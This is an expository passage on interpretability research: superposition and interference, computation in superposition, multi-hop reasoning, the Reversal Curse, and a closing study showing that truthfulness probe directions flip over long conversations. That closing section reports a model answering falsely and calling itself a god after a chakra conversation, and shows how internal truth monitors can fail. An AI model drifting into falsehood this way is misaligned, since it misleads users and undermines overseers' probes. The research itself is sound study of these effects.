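A polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of interference. Interference depends only on the angles between features, not on how they line up with the neurons. The rotated red and blue directions, for example, were perpendicular and so did not interfere, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Arithmetic provides another case. A network can multiply x by y with the identity

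xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate the two squares with ordinary neurons. For x = 3 and y = 1, this gives 4 − 1 = 3. Some of these neurons respond to x + y, so they will respond when either number is large. A researcher who tested x and y separately might call them polysemantic. But there are only two quantities to represent, and two dimensions are enough for them.

A network might also represent concepts without giving each one its own direction. For example, it could number eight animals in binary and store the three digits on three neurons. Each neuron would respond to four animals, even though the digits don't interfere with one another. Or a neuron may have a single meaning that the researcher doesn't recognise. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond both to heating the gas and to letting it mix with another gas, which would look like two unrelated features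 to somebody who had never studied thermodynamics.

Evidence of interference has to show that directions overlap and that the overlap changes what some later step reads. A neuron with mixed responses is not enough. This is especially clear in the residual stream, whose individual numbers, unlike the neurons inside a layer, have no special status. One could rotate all of them, adjust the weights that read and write them, and get an equivalent model.

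### Computing with compressed features

So far the network has only stored features and read them back. An inference has to combine them, and interference could do more damage there because the result of one step becomes the input to the next.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute while its features share neurons. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which could be positive or negative. Each feature normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 100 features would take 200. When the features were sparse enough, the network learned to compute absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

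In a network that computes the absolute value of each feature, some neurons divide their capacity unequally between two features, which confines most of the interference to one of them. For example, a neuron might read feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −1/2, then write to A's output with a weight of 1/2 and to B's with a weight of 2. If B is −1 and A is 0, the neuron's activation is 1/2, and it writes the correct value of 1 for B and a small false value of 1/4 for A. If A is 1 and B is 0, the activation is 2, and the neuron writes the correct value of 1 for A but a false value of 4 for B. A second neuron cancels this larger error by suppressing B's output whenever A is positive.

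*Compressed Computation* (2025) cautions that, because the hidden layer is smaller than the input, it is hard to tell computation in superposition from other ways of fitting a calculation into a few neurons in this experiment. A mathematical construction avoids that uncertainty. The most developed one is in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a rough write-up called *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*.

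The basic task is to compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. This is the logical operation AND, which is needed for rules such as "if it is red and round, it is an apple." A single neuron can compute it for one pair of on/off features, because ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so using a separate neuron for each pair would be wasteful.

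Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Its activation is the number of active features in the subset minus one, or zero if none is active. To find out whether two features are both present, one averages all the neurons connected to both. Suppose four neurons are connected to both "red" and "round", and one of the four is also connected to "wet":

- If red and round are present, all four activations are 1, and the average is 1.
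- If only red is present, all four are 0, and the average is 0.
- If red and wet are present, one activation is 1, and the average is 0.25, although nothing is round.

The 0.25 is interference. Averaging over more neurons reduces the effect of any one misleading neuron. Hänni and colleagues prove that if only a few features are ever active at once and the number of features m is large enough, the error can be made arbitrarily small with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. If the inputs are stored separately, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m.

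The phrase "large enough" matters because the number of neurons in the proof is proportional to log⁸m/ε², where m is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 features, log⁸m alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs. This isn't an estimate of the neurons needed, because the proof doesn't specify the constant factor. But it shows that the theorem describes how the number of neurons grows with the number of features and doesn't establish what happens in a network of a particular size.

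The proof also uses a stricter standard than the toy model does. Elhage and colleagues judge a network by its average error, and the pentagon succeeds by that measure. Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be within ε of the truth for every sufficiently sparse input. The pentagon fails this test once an input can contain two features, because a feature that is present can read 0.19.

Requiring readings within a small ε of 0 or 1 ensures that the next layer can combine features with AND. Linear separability does not guarantee this. A feature is linearly separable if some direction always gives higher readings when it is present than when it is absent, but the gap between those readings can be tiny, and the next layer may be unable to combine two such features. Similarly, in the argument about turtles and Ferraris, an approximate meaning was good enough only if the premises were true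 by a wide margin.

Another of their theorems shows that the AND of any two features can be read off a wide enough layer with random weights. A probe could therefore find "red and round" in a network that had learned nothing about it. A false reading can affect the network's answer only if the network itself uses that reading.

### Errors from layer to layer

If each layer computes with slightly wrong values, the errors can grow exponentially. An error of 0.02 that doubles at every layer becomes 0.64 after five layers, so a value that should be 0 ends up closer to 1. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting an error-correction layer after each layer of logic. The added layer takes in the compressed features and returns them with less interference.

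A threshold is the simplest way to do this for one feature. For example, two neurons can compute

clean(z) = ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5)

This turns any reading up to 0.25 into 0 and any reading from 0.75 upwards into 1, and it pushes the values in between away from 0.5. (Using two extra neurons for every feature would defeat the purpose of superposition. What the theorem adds is that a network can reduce the interference while the features stay compressed.)

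| Reading | After one cleaning | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.19 (present feature in the pentagon) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 (absent feature in the pentagon) | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Cleaning removes small errors but makes large ones worse. In the pentagon, the absent feature had a reading of 0.62 before cleaning, which a later step might have handled as uncertain. After two rounds, the reading is 0.97 and the two features that caused the false reading have disappeared, so a later step could not detect the error.

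Hänni and colleagues show that a network with such layers and d neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit with roughly d^1.5 features per layer. The circuit can be very deep, but only a few features may be active at each stage. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, which is a strong guarantee for average performance but still permits occasional failures of the kind the pentagon illustrates.

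Real networks may correct errors too. As weak evidence, Hänni and colleagues cite experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel on GPT-2, in which changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output until they became large enough. They also point out that their theory covers only on/off features, that nobody knows whether most features in real networks are sparse, and that the whole approach could be confused.

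Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ features, such as the ANDs of chosen pairs, and they give a construction that nearly achieves this bound. Storing the features without computing them can take as few as log m′ neurons. For a million features, that is about 3,700 neurons to compute them and 14 to store them, ignoring constant factors. A vector can therefore hold many more features than a layer of the same width can compute with.

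Their lower bound for the number of parameters, the network's adjustable weights, is on the order of m′ log m′, so parameters offer no comparable saving. Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion in *Circuits in Superposition*, which packs many small networks, rather than many logic gates, into a large one. How many fit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not neurons.

These bounds limit what superposition can do, but we have to examine trained models to find out how close real networks come to the limit and how often they make mistakes.

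### Interference weights in a small language model

Interference affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. In the toy model, the connection from feature j to the reading of feature i has strength wᵢ · wⱼ. Ideally, this would be 1 from a feature to itself and 0 between different features. The pentagon's values of 0.31 and −0.81 are interference weights, the term *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses for connections that exist only because the features share dimensions.

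Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on the same task from different random starting points. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one had no relation to those in the other. In a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so one can't find the interference by looking for small weights. They ask readers to treat these results like those a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

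In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They calculated the direct effect of each token or feature on each of the others and on the output, which gave about 331 million connections. To test whether a connection helps, they removed it and measured how much better or worse the model predicted the next token.

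The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. The model still predicts "E" correctly. Each part of the network that contributes to the output gives its highest score to a different wrong token, such as "ely" or "ATION", but "E" is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all of them. Errors from different sources seldom raise the same wrong token, so they tend to be outweighed when the network adds the scores together.

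The connections with the largest effects on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, with effects at least ten times as large as those of the most harmful ones. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, the total benefit was about 13 times the total harm, based on adding up the effects of removing each connection on its own. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, which amounts to giving the correct token about 1% less probability on average.

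This is the most direct evidence that interference makes a trained language model's predictions worse, but also that the damage is usually small. There are two reasons for caution. The model was still improving when training stopped, so some of the harmful connections may be due to unfinished learning rather than a lasting consequence of shared dimensions. The model also has only one layer, so it has no long chain of steps through which an error could grow.

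### Reducing the overlap in a larger model

Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the interference and see what changed. They placed a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model, so that all the information had to pass through it. They trained the autoencoder with a penalty on the overlap between its feature directions, then adapted the rest of the model to it. For comparison, they repeated the process without the penalty.

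Next they chose 12 features that stood for men's first names and 30 arithmetic word problems about men. Whenever the feature for one name became active, they switched it off and added the feature for another. If features don't interfere, the new name should appear in the solution and everything else should stay the same. The correct new name appeared 62.2% of the time with no penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty.

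They also measured how much of the original text survived the swap. Slightly more survived with the strongest penalty than with no penalty, but less survived with the two weaker penalties. So on this measure at least, the benefit doesn't increase steadily as the overlap falls. Reducing the overlap may also have changed which concepts the features stood for, since each version of the autoencoder was trained separately.

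The swaps had little effect on the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one connected with aquariums, the model wrote about Aquaman but still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. The name in a word problem has no bearing on the answer, as Miller and colleagues point out, so the experiment doesn't test whether overlap leads to wrong answers. It does show that overlap makes it harder to change one feature without disturbing others.

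Another of their results bears indirectly on that question. The model's accuracy on a standard set of arithmetic problems was about the same with and without the penalty. If interference at that layer had been a major cause of its mistakes, less overlap should have improved the score. This is only weak evidence, because the penalty affected a single layer and the model had been retrained to work with it.

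### Interference and wrong answers

The clearest link between superposition and wrong outputs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. In a network with superposition, an attacker can change the reading of one feature by altering any feature that overlaps with it. The attacker can make small changes to many features at once and choose their signs so that all the interference adds up. Sparsity offers little protection because the attacker is looking for combinations of features that rarely occur.

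Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, and that the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to apply this to real networks, where adversarial examples have other good explanations. According to Miller and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis proposed in 2025 that adversarial examples are a consequence of superposition. Miller and colleagues suggest that making features more nearly perpendicular might therefore make models more robust, but they haven't tested this.

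None of these experiments traces a language model's wrong answer on a reasoning problem to interference between particular features, and possibly nobody has done so yet. To show this convincingly, researchers would need to find a feature that a later step reads although no earlier step wrote it. They would then have to remove only the part of that reading that comes from overlapping features and show that the wrong answer becomes right. Whether the mistake was an equivocation would still depend on what the shared vector represented at each step.

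## Whether two steps of an inference use the same internal concept

A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" seems to combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. "Texas" is the middle term, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model reasons this way, one step has to write a representation of Texas into the activations and a later step has to read it. But the model might have memorised the whole completion, in which case there is no intermediate representation whose content could shift between steps.

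### Finding Texas inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that imitates the original's computations using 30 million features, many of which a person can label by looking at the texts that activate them. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect one another and the output.

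In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features hardly changed. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to see which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

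This is good evidence that a later step uses the representation of Texas, at least for this prompt. It doesn't show how often models reason this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those.

### What a swap can show

The change from Texas to California is a kind of interchange intervention. In its simplest form, the method takes three runs:

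1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and record the answer.
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt and save an activation from the middle of the network.
3. Run it on the Dallas prompt again, but paste in the saved activation.

If the answer changes to Sacramento, later steps depend on that activation, which a probe alone couldn't show.

A more direct test of whether a concept keeps its meaning is to replace an activation with one from another context that should have the same content. For example, one could take the representation of Texas from a question about Houston and put it into the question about Dallas. If the model still answers Austin, the later step can use a representation of Texas formed in a different context.

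Both tests can mislead. A swap may fail because the model used a shortcut or kept a second copy of the information elsewhere. It may also succeed for the wrong reason if the activation for California already contains the answer "Sacramento".

### Missed and invalid inferences

Suppose a model stores "Dallas is in Texas" with one vector for Texas and "the capital of Texas is Austin" with another, and nothing connects the two vectors. The model has both facts but can't combine them. Kripke describes a man in a similar position, who thinks Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are different people and so can't conclude that some politician plays the piano well.

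Suppose one step of an inference produces a vector representing Georgia, the country where Stalin was born, and a later step uses the same vector to represent the American state. The model would conclude that Stalin was born in a place whose capital is Atlanta. It is true that Stalin was born in Georgia and that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia, but these facts concern different Georgias, so the inference commits the fallacy of four terms.

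| | Representations | Contents | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | two, unconnected | one | misses a valid conclusion |
| Georgia | one | two | draws an invalid conclusion |

Only the Georgia case is equivocation. The Texas case is closer to the opposite fault, because the contents match but the model treats them as if they didn't. We can't tell from a wrong answer alone which fault occurred, since a model that fails to connect two facts still has to output something.

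### Why models that know both facts fail to combine them

Most research on two-step questions has studied missed inferences. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, reports that LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity (the item that links the two facts, such as Texas) but often failed to apply it to the second step. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *Hopping Too Late* (Eden Biran and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that even when a model retrieves the bridge entity, its higher layers often don't use it.

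Zhang and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. They adapted the data from Boshi Wang and others' *Grokked Transformers* (2024). (Grokking is when a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorised the training examples.) Their tests followed Jiaran Ye and colleagues' *How do transformers learn implicit reasoning?* (2025).

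The data consisted of 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The model saw all of these facts during training, along with 273,600 two-step questions. However, the researchers kept 2,000 of the facts out of the two-step questions, so the model saw them only in isolation. The tests then combined isolated facts with practised ones:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
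|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | eventually perfect |
| isolated | practised | improves later in training |
| practised | isolated | stays near chance |
| isolated | isolated | stays near chance |

The model had learned each individual fact, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its failures. To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues located the representation of the bridge entity in the fifth layer's output and replaced it with the representation of the same entity from another fact. This is the Houston test with invented entities instead of cities and states.

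Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. The model was answering its training questions by rote, and its representation of an entity depended heavily on the fact that had produced it. As training continued, representations from practised facts became interchangeable, and accuracy on new combinations of those facts rose at the same time. Representations from isolated facts became interchangeable later, when accuracy on questions that begin with an isolated fact also improved. Replacing the bridge entity with random noise damaged performance, so the model was using that position. The timing suggests that a consistent representation lets the model combine facts in new ways, although it doesn't prove this.

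A consistent bridge entity was still not enough when the second fact was isolated. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the model stores its facts. Suppose "the capital of Texas is Austin" is isolated. When the prompt contains "Texas" and "capital", the lower layers retrieve Austin and the upper layers only have to convert that representation into a word. In a two-step question, Texas doesn't appear until the fifth layer, and the upper layers have never learned to go from Texas to Austin.

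In line with this explanation, a simple linear formula could predict the final activations from those of the fifth layer almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-step questions. If the upper layers treated the representation of Texas as a finished answer, the model would output "Texas". That answer would be wrong, but the representation would still mean Texas, so the error wouldn't be equivocation.

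The representation of the bridge entity that the model inferred at layer 5 was almost perpendicular to the one it formed at layer 1 when it read the entity in the prompt (cosine −0.003). Zhang and colleagues then trained a looped version that runs the same four layers twice, which forces those layers to handle both representations. The cosine rose to 0.81, and accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. In a test with real facts in ordinary language, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

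*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified transformer can combine two facts if its training includes "identity bridges", examples that link an entity's role as the answer to one fact with its role as the subject of another. These examples align the entity's two representations. Without them, the representations stay nearly perpendicular and two-step reasoning fails, even though the model has learned both facts. The proof depends on the simplified setting, so it doesn't establish that large language models need identity bridges.

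### Steps that don't happen in order

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that real models often don't follow the sequence suggested above, in which the model first finds the bridge entity and then uses it. In questions with four steps, the final answer could be decoded from Llama 3's activations in earlier layers than the first bridge entity. The two were decoded at different positions in the text, and being able to decode an item doesn't show that the model uses it. Still, if a model reaches its answer without reading the bridge entity, it has not reused an intermediate representation, and the inference fails the first condition of the working test for equivocation.

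Even in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, the steps can overlap. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) describes a bridge entity as both the value that one step retrieves and part of the key for the next step's lookup. Signs of the next entity develop in the activations while signs of the current one are still present. Using Texas first as an answer and then as a key is harmless, because it means Texas both times. A later step would go wrong if it picked out the wrong one of two entities present in the same activations, as can happen when a tensor product is read with the wrong role vector. It would then continue from an entity that doesn't belong at that point in the chain.

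### The Reversal Curse

Some missed inferences need only one fact. A language model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" in training often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Researchers call this the Reversal Curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that it comes from two weaknesses in how transformers represent concepts:

- *Inconsistency*: the model represents Mary Stone in one way when she is the subject of a sentence and in another when she is the answer, and it fails to connect the two.
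- *Entanglement*: the representations of different people overlap while the model is learning, so a change to one also changes the other.

The "binding problem" in the title of Wang and Sun's paper is an old question in neuroscience about how a brain combines information from different places into a single percept or concept. For example, a person can read about the host city of the 2024 Olympics and the centre of the French Revolution and connect both with Paris. Wang and Sun think transformers are bad at making such connections.

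They first removed names from the task and gave each entity its own learned vector, so Mary Stone was a single item whether she was the subject of a fact or the answer. They trained the model on both directions of the facts about one group of entities, so that it could learn the general rule. For a second group, they trained it on only one direction and tested it on the other.

Ordinary transformers did well on this task. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on, then averages the results. Across 16 combinations of model depth and data size, the scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98. Each score comes from the saved version of the model that did best on the test, so the scores are slightly inflated, but they show that a transformer can learn to reverse a fact.

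Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and surname. Standard models that predicted these names got 0.0% of the reversed facts right, whatever their depth. Accuracy is a stricter measure than reciprocal rank, but that can't account for such a large difference.

The model has the information that the two people are married but fails to infer the relation in the other direction. Nothing in the result suggests that it takes "Mary Stone" to mean two different people.

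### How learning about one person changes another

Entanglement is more interesting for equivocation, because it involves different contents that share part of their machinery. Wang and Sun derive the effect for the last layer that turns a name into a representation of a person. Let a and b be the representations of two people. Each is a weighted sum of the same vectors vᵢ, and the weights are the activations of the layer's neurons:

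a = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

b = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + …

Training can't change a and b directly. It can only change the vectors they are made of. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients, which point in the directions that would increase the model's error if a or b moved that way. With a step size of η, training changes each vᵢ by −η(αᵢg_a + βᵢg_b). Multiplying each of these changes by αᵢ and adding them up gives the change in a:

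Δa = −η‖α‖²g_a − η(α · β)g_b

The first term is the correction for a. The second is the correction for b, which also changes a in proportion to α · β, the overlap between the two sets of activations. The formula leaves out some parts of the network and treats the activations as constant during the step.

Suppose Mary Stone has the activations α = (1, 1, 0) and Mary Hill has β = (0, 1, 1), perhaps because the second neuron responds to "Mary". Then ‖α‖² and ‖β‖² are both 2 and α · β is 1, so a training update meant to change only Mary Hill's representation also moves Mary Stone's half as far in the same direction. If the two shared no active neurons, Mary Stone's representation wouldn't move.

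Entanglement happens during learning. Wang and Sun say that concepts can share structure once learning is over, and that this is often useful. Entanglement changes what the network has stored, whereas interference between active features distorts how it reads a single input. Suppose the model came to treat Mary Stone as a carpenter because it had learned that Mary Hill is one. It would have a false premise, but an argument from that premise could still be valid.

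In an extreme case, though, entanglement could make equivocation possible. If training merged the two women's representations completely, the model would have one vector for two people, much as Fred had one name for two ants. It might then combine a fact about Mary Stone with a fact about Mary Hill. Whether that counted as equivocation would depend on whether the merged vector still had a definite content each time the model used it. Wang and Sun measured only failures to reverse facts, so their results don't show that this happens.

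### Remedies for the Reversal Curse

To address inconsistency, Wang and Sun adapted the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The model predicts the representation that its own lower layers would produce for the right person, instead of predicting the next name. Mary Stone therefore has the same kind of representation whether she is the subject or the answer.

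This model could reverse facts, but it did so less well as depth increased. In the table, recognition layers turn names into concepts, and semantic layers then process those concepts. A perfect score is 1, and each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Semantic layers per recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
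| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The decline fits the entanglement account, since distortions should accumulate from layer to layer. Overlapping names also made performance worse. In the standard set-up, ten people shared each first name and each surname. When 20 people shared each name, the deeper models' scores could fall almost to zero.

Making the model wider helped only a little. Adding a memory layer, a very wide layer in which few units are active at a time, helped much more. It gives different names almost separate sets of active units, so α · β is close to zero and information about one person interferes little with information about another. But a memory layer did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle and that entanglement matters only once a model has overcome it.

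Wang and Sun also used the combined design for chains of arithmetic. A model that has stored that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z can compute 8, but it must then attach the 8 to Z before it can use Z in another sum. Their model did this over several steps and scored higher than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025, on problems with up to about 6,500 facts. The comparison favored their model, because it had trained on this kind of problem and had the facts in its weights, while the others had to search for them in a long prompt.

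These remedies require knowing in advance where the concepts are and that each name belongs to exactly one concept. Wang and Sun acknowledge that the memory layer would impede learning if two names referred to the same thing. A name that refers to two things would presumably cause a different problem. If the layer, which is meant to prevent missed inferences, gave "Georgia" one vector for both the country and the state, the model could make invalid inferences by combining facts about the two.

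### A shared format for intermediate results

The small models in these experiments represented an inferred entity in the same format as an entity in the prompt only after they were redesigned. Large models may develop a common format without such a redesign. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), from Anthropic, argues that Claude models represent some intermediate results in a form that many later processes can use.

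The method measures how a small change in the activations at each layer affects which words the model is likely to output, now or later in the text, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. This gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction at each layer. The researchers can then exchange two concepts by swapping the strengths of their directions without changing the rest of the activation.

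The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produces a representation of "spider" in the model, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing this representation with the one for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

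The swap might have worked because the direction for "ant" already partly encoded the answer "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

The researchers also constructed representations of the intermediate concepts by a different method and split each into two parts. The part that matched the word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the word directions. This helps clarify what counts as the vehicle in a network, since two activation vectors can differ in most respects and still pass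 the same intermediate result to the next step.

A further experiment comes close to testing whether different steps read one representation in the same way. The researchers replaced the model's representation of France with that of China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, using the same swap each time. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

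When the swap works for several questions, different steps are using the same content from the same vector, as a valid inference requires. The failures are harder to interpret because they were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in this format, so the model was probably using another representation. A failure would be evidence of equivocation only if it showed a later step using the vector as a different concept, for example if the model treated it as China when naming the capital and as Japan when naming the language.

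Even with a shared format, the model may keep more than one copy of a concept. In a test with eight passages, the researchers swapped the model's internal representation of a passage's language, for example replacing Spanish with French. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous writer in that language, named a French author, but it continued the text in fluent Spanish. The step that continues the text evidently gets the language from another source. In normal use both sources would agree, and they disagreed here because the researchers had changed one of them.

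The method also finds only one direction for each word, so "Georgia" gets the same direction whether it means the country or the state. The published swaps don't address this problem. A later step that used only this direction could equivocate, though other active directions, such as those for "Tbilisi" or "Atlanta", might resolve the ambiguity. The single direction is a product of the method, so the model may well distinguish the two Georgias in a way the method can't detect.

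### What a network does with a middle term

In a syllogism, the middle term is visible in the text. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium, a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, completes

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The correct ending is C. The researchers counted the model as right if it gave C a higher probability than B.

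They then changed the second B to another letter, such as D. The premises now share no term, so C no longer follows. By pasting activations from the original run into the altered run, they found which parts of the network respond to the repeated middle term. Most of the work is done by attention heads, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. The process has four stages:

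1. Early heads favour B, because "all A are" was followed by B in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice.
3. Another head lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and C becomes the preferred answer.

The model reaches C largely by suppressing the middle term. Kim and colleagues call this error correction and point out that an expert would apply a rule of inference instead. They found similar patterns in several other small models, but Qwen models suppressed the middle term at a different position.

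The usual mistake in this experiment is again a missed inference. If the model prefers B, the middle term, it completes the argument with "all A are B", which repeats a premise. GPT-2 Medium was right 67% of the time on this form but only 4% on Camestres, the form of the argument that no woman is rational. If the model prefers the middle term in that argument, it produces "no woman is a man", which is also a premise. The scoring compares only two possible endings, so it gives little evidence of how readily the model draws conclusions that don't follow.

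The letters in these syllogisms have no meanings to shift, and Kim and colleagues did not test an ambiguous middle term. One could adapt their experiment with the prompt "All the clubs in the bag are bats. All bats are mammals. Therefore, all the clubs in the bag are". If the heads detect repetition by spelling, the second "bats" should trigger the same suppression as the second B, and the model should tend to answer "mammals". If they depend on the word's sense, their response should be weaker, as it was when the second B was replaced with a D.

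Ait Hou and Hwa found that a shared word produces more overlap in GPT-2 than a shared meaning, which makes the spelling account plausible. But the model's final answer alone wouldn't show whether that account is correct. Kim and colleagues found that when the premises were false, the heads they had identified couldn't reproduce the model's performance alone, apparently because other heads bring in knowledge of the world. A model might therefore reject "mammals" because it has learned that clubs are not animals, even if the heads that match the two premises treat "bats" as the same term in both.

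## Directions that change their meaning during a conversation

The experiments on Texas and spiders traced steps within a single short prompt. A conversation can run for many turns, and a researcher who labels a direction in the activations at the start may still be relying on that label at the end. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether such labels stay accurate. They took a direction that separates true from false answers in short prompts and found that later in a conversation it can rank false answers above true ones.

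### Fitting a direction for factuality

The main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. The researchers collected yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation vector at the answer word. This gave them one vector for the true answer and one for the false answer to each question, regardless of which answer the model would have chosen.

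They then trained a probe to separate the true answers from the false ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)], summing over the questions

where a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it subtracts 5. A negative margin therefore means that false answers score higher overall, though a few large reversals can produce one even if most questions haven't flipped.

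### Opposite day

The first test used a prompt of three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The other two are examples, and in one of them the assistant claims that the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone shrank the gap between the scores of true and false answers to new questions, and after the examples the false answers scored higher. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also flipped, and both results appeared again in another model, Qwen3 14B.

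Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction had always tracked the expected answer rather than the truth. Training encourages models to answer truthfully, so in an ordinary prompt the true answer is also the expected one. A direction that tracks the expected answer will therefore separate true from false in ordinary prompts, but fail when a prompt calls for falsehoods.

They therefore fitted a second direction on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day versions of the general questions. To do well on both, this direction must score the true answer higher even when the prompt asks for the false one. They used it in the main experiments.

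### Two long conversations

The researchers replayed two conversations that other models had produced, as if Gemma had taken part in them. One, from earlier published work, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

The margin for general questions stayed positive throughout both conversations. The margin for questions on the conversation's own topic became negative in both, even though the new direction could withstand opposite day. Gemma's answers changed along similar lines. The figures are the percentages it answered correctly:

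| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| the model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The chakra conversation is easier to interpret than one about whether a model has experiences, because the true answers are clearer. After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every chakra question wrong but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, so it hadn't simply been confused by a long prompt. It also did worse on questions such as whether it is a large language model, perhaps because the conversation had given it a different role.

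Replaying somebody else's words could be an artificial test, so the researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, and the scores flipped in much the same way. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. When the researchers ended the chakra conversation with an added exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the chakra scores moved much of the way back to their original values.

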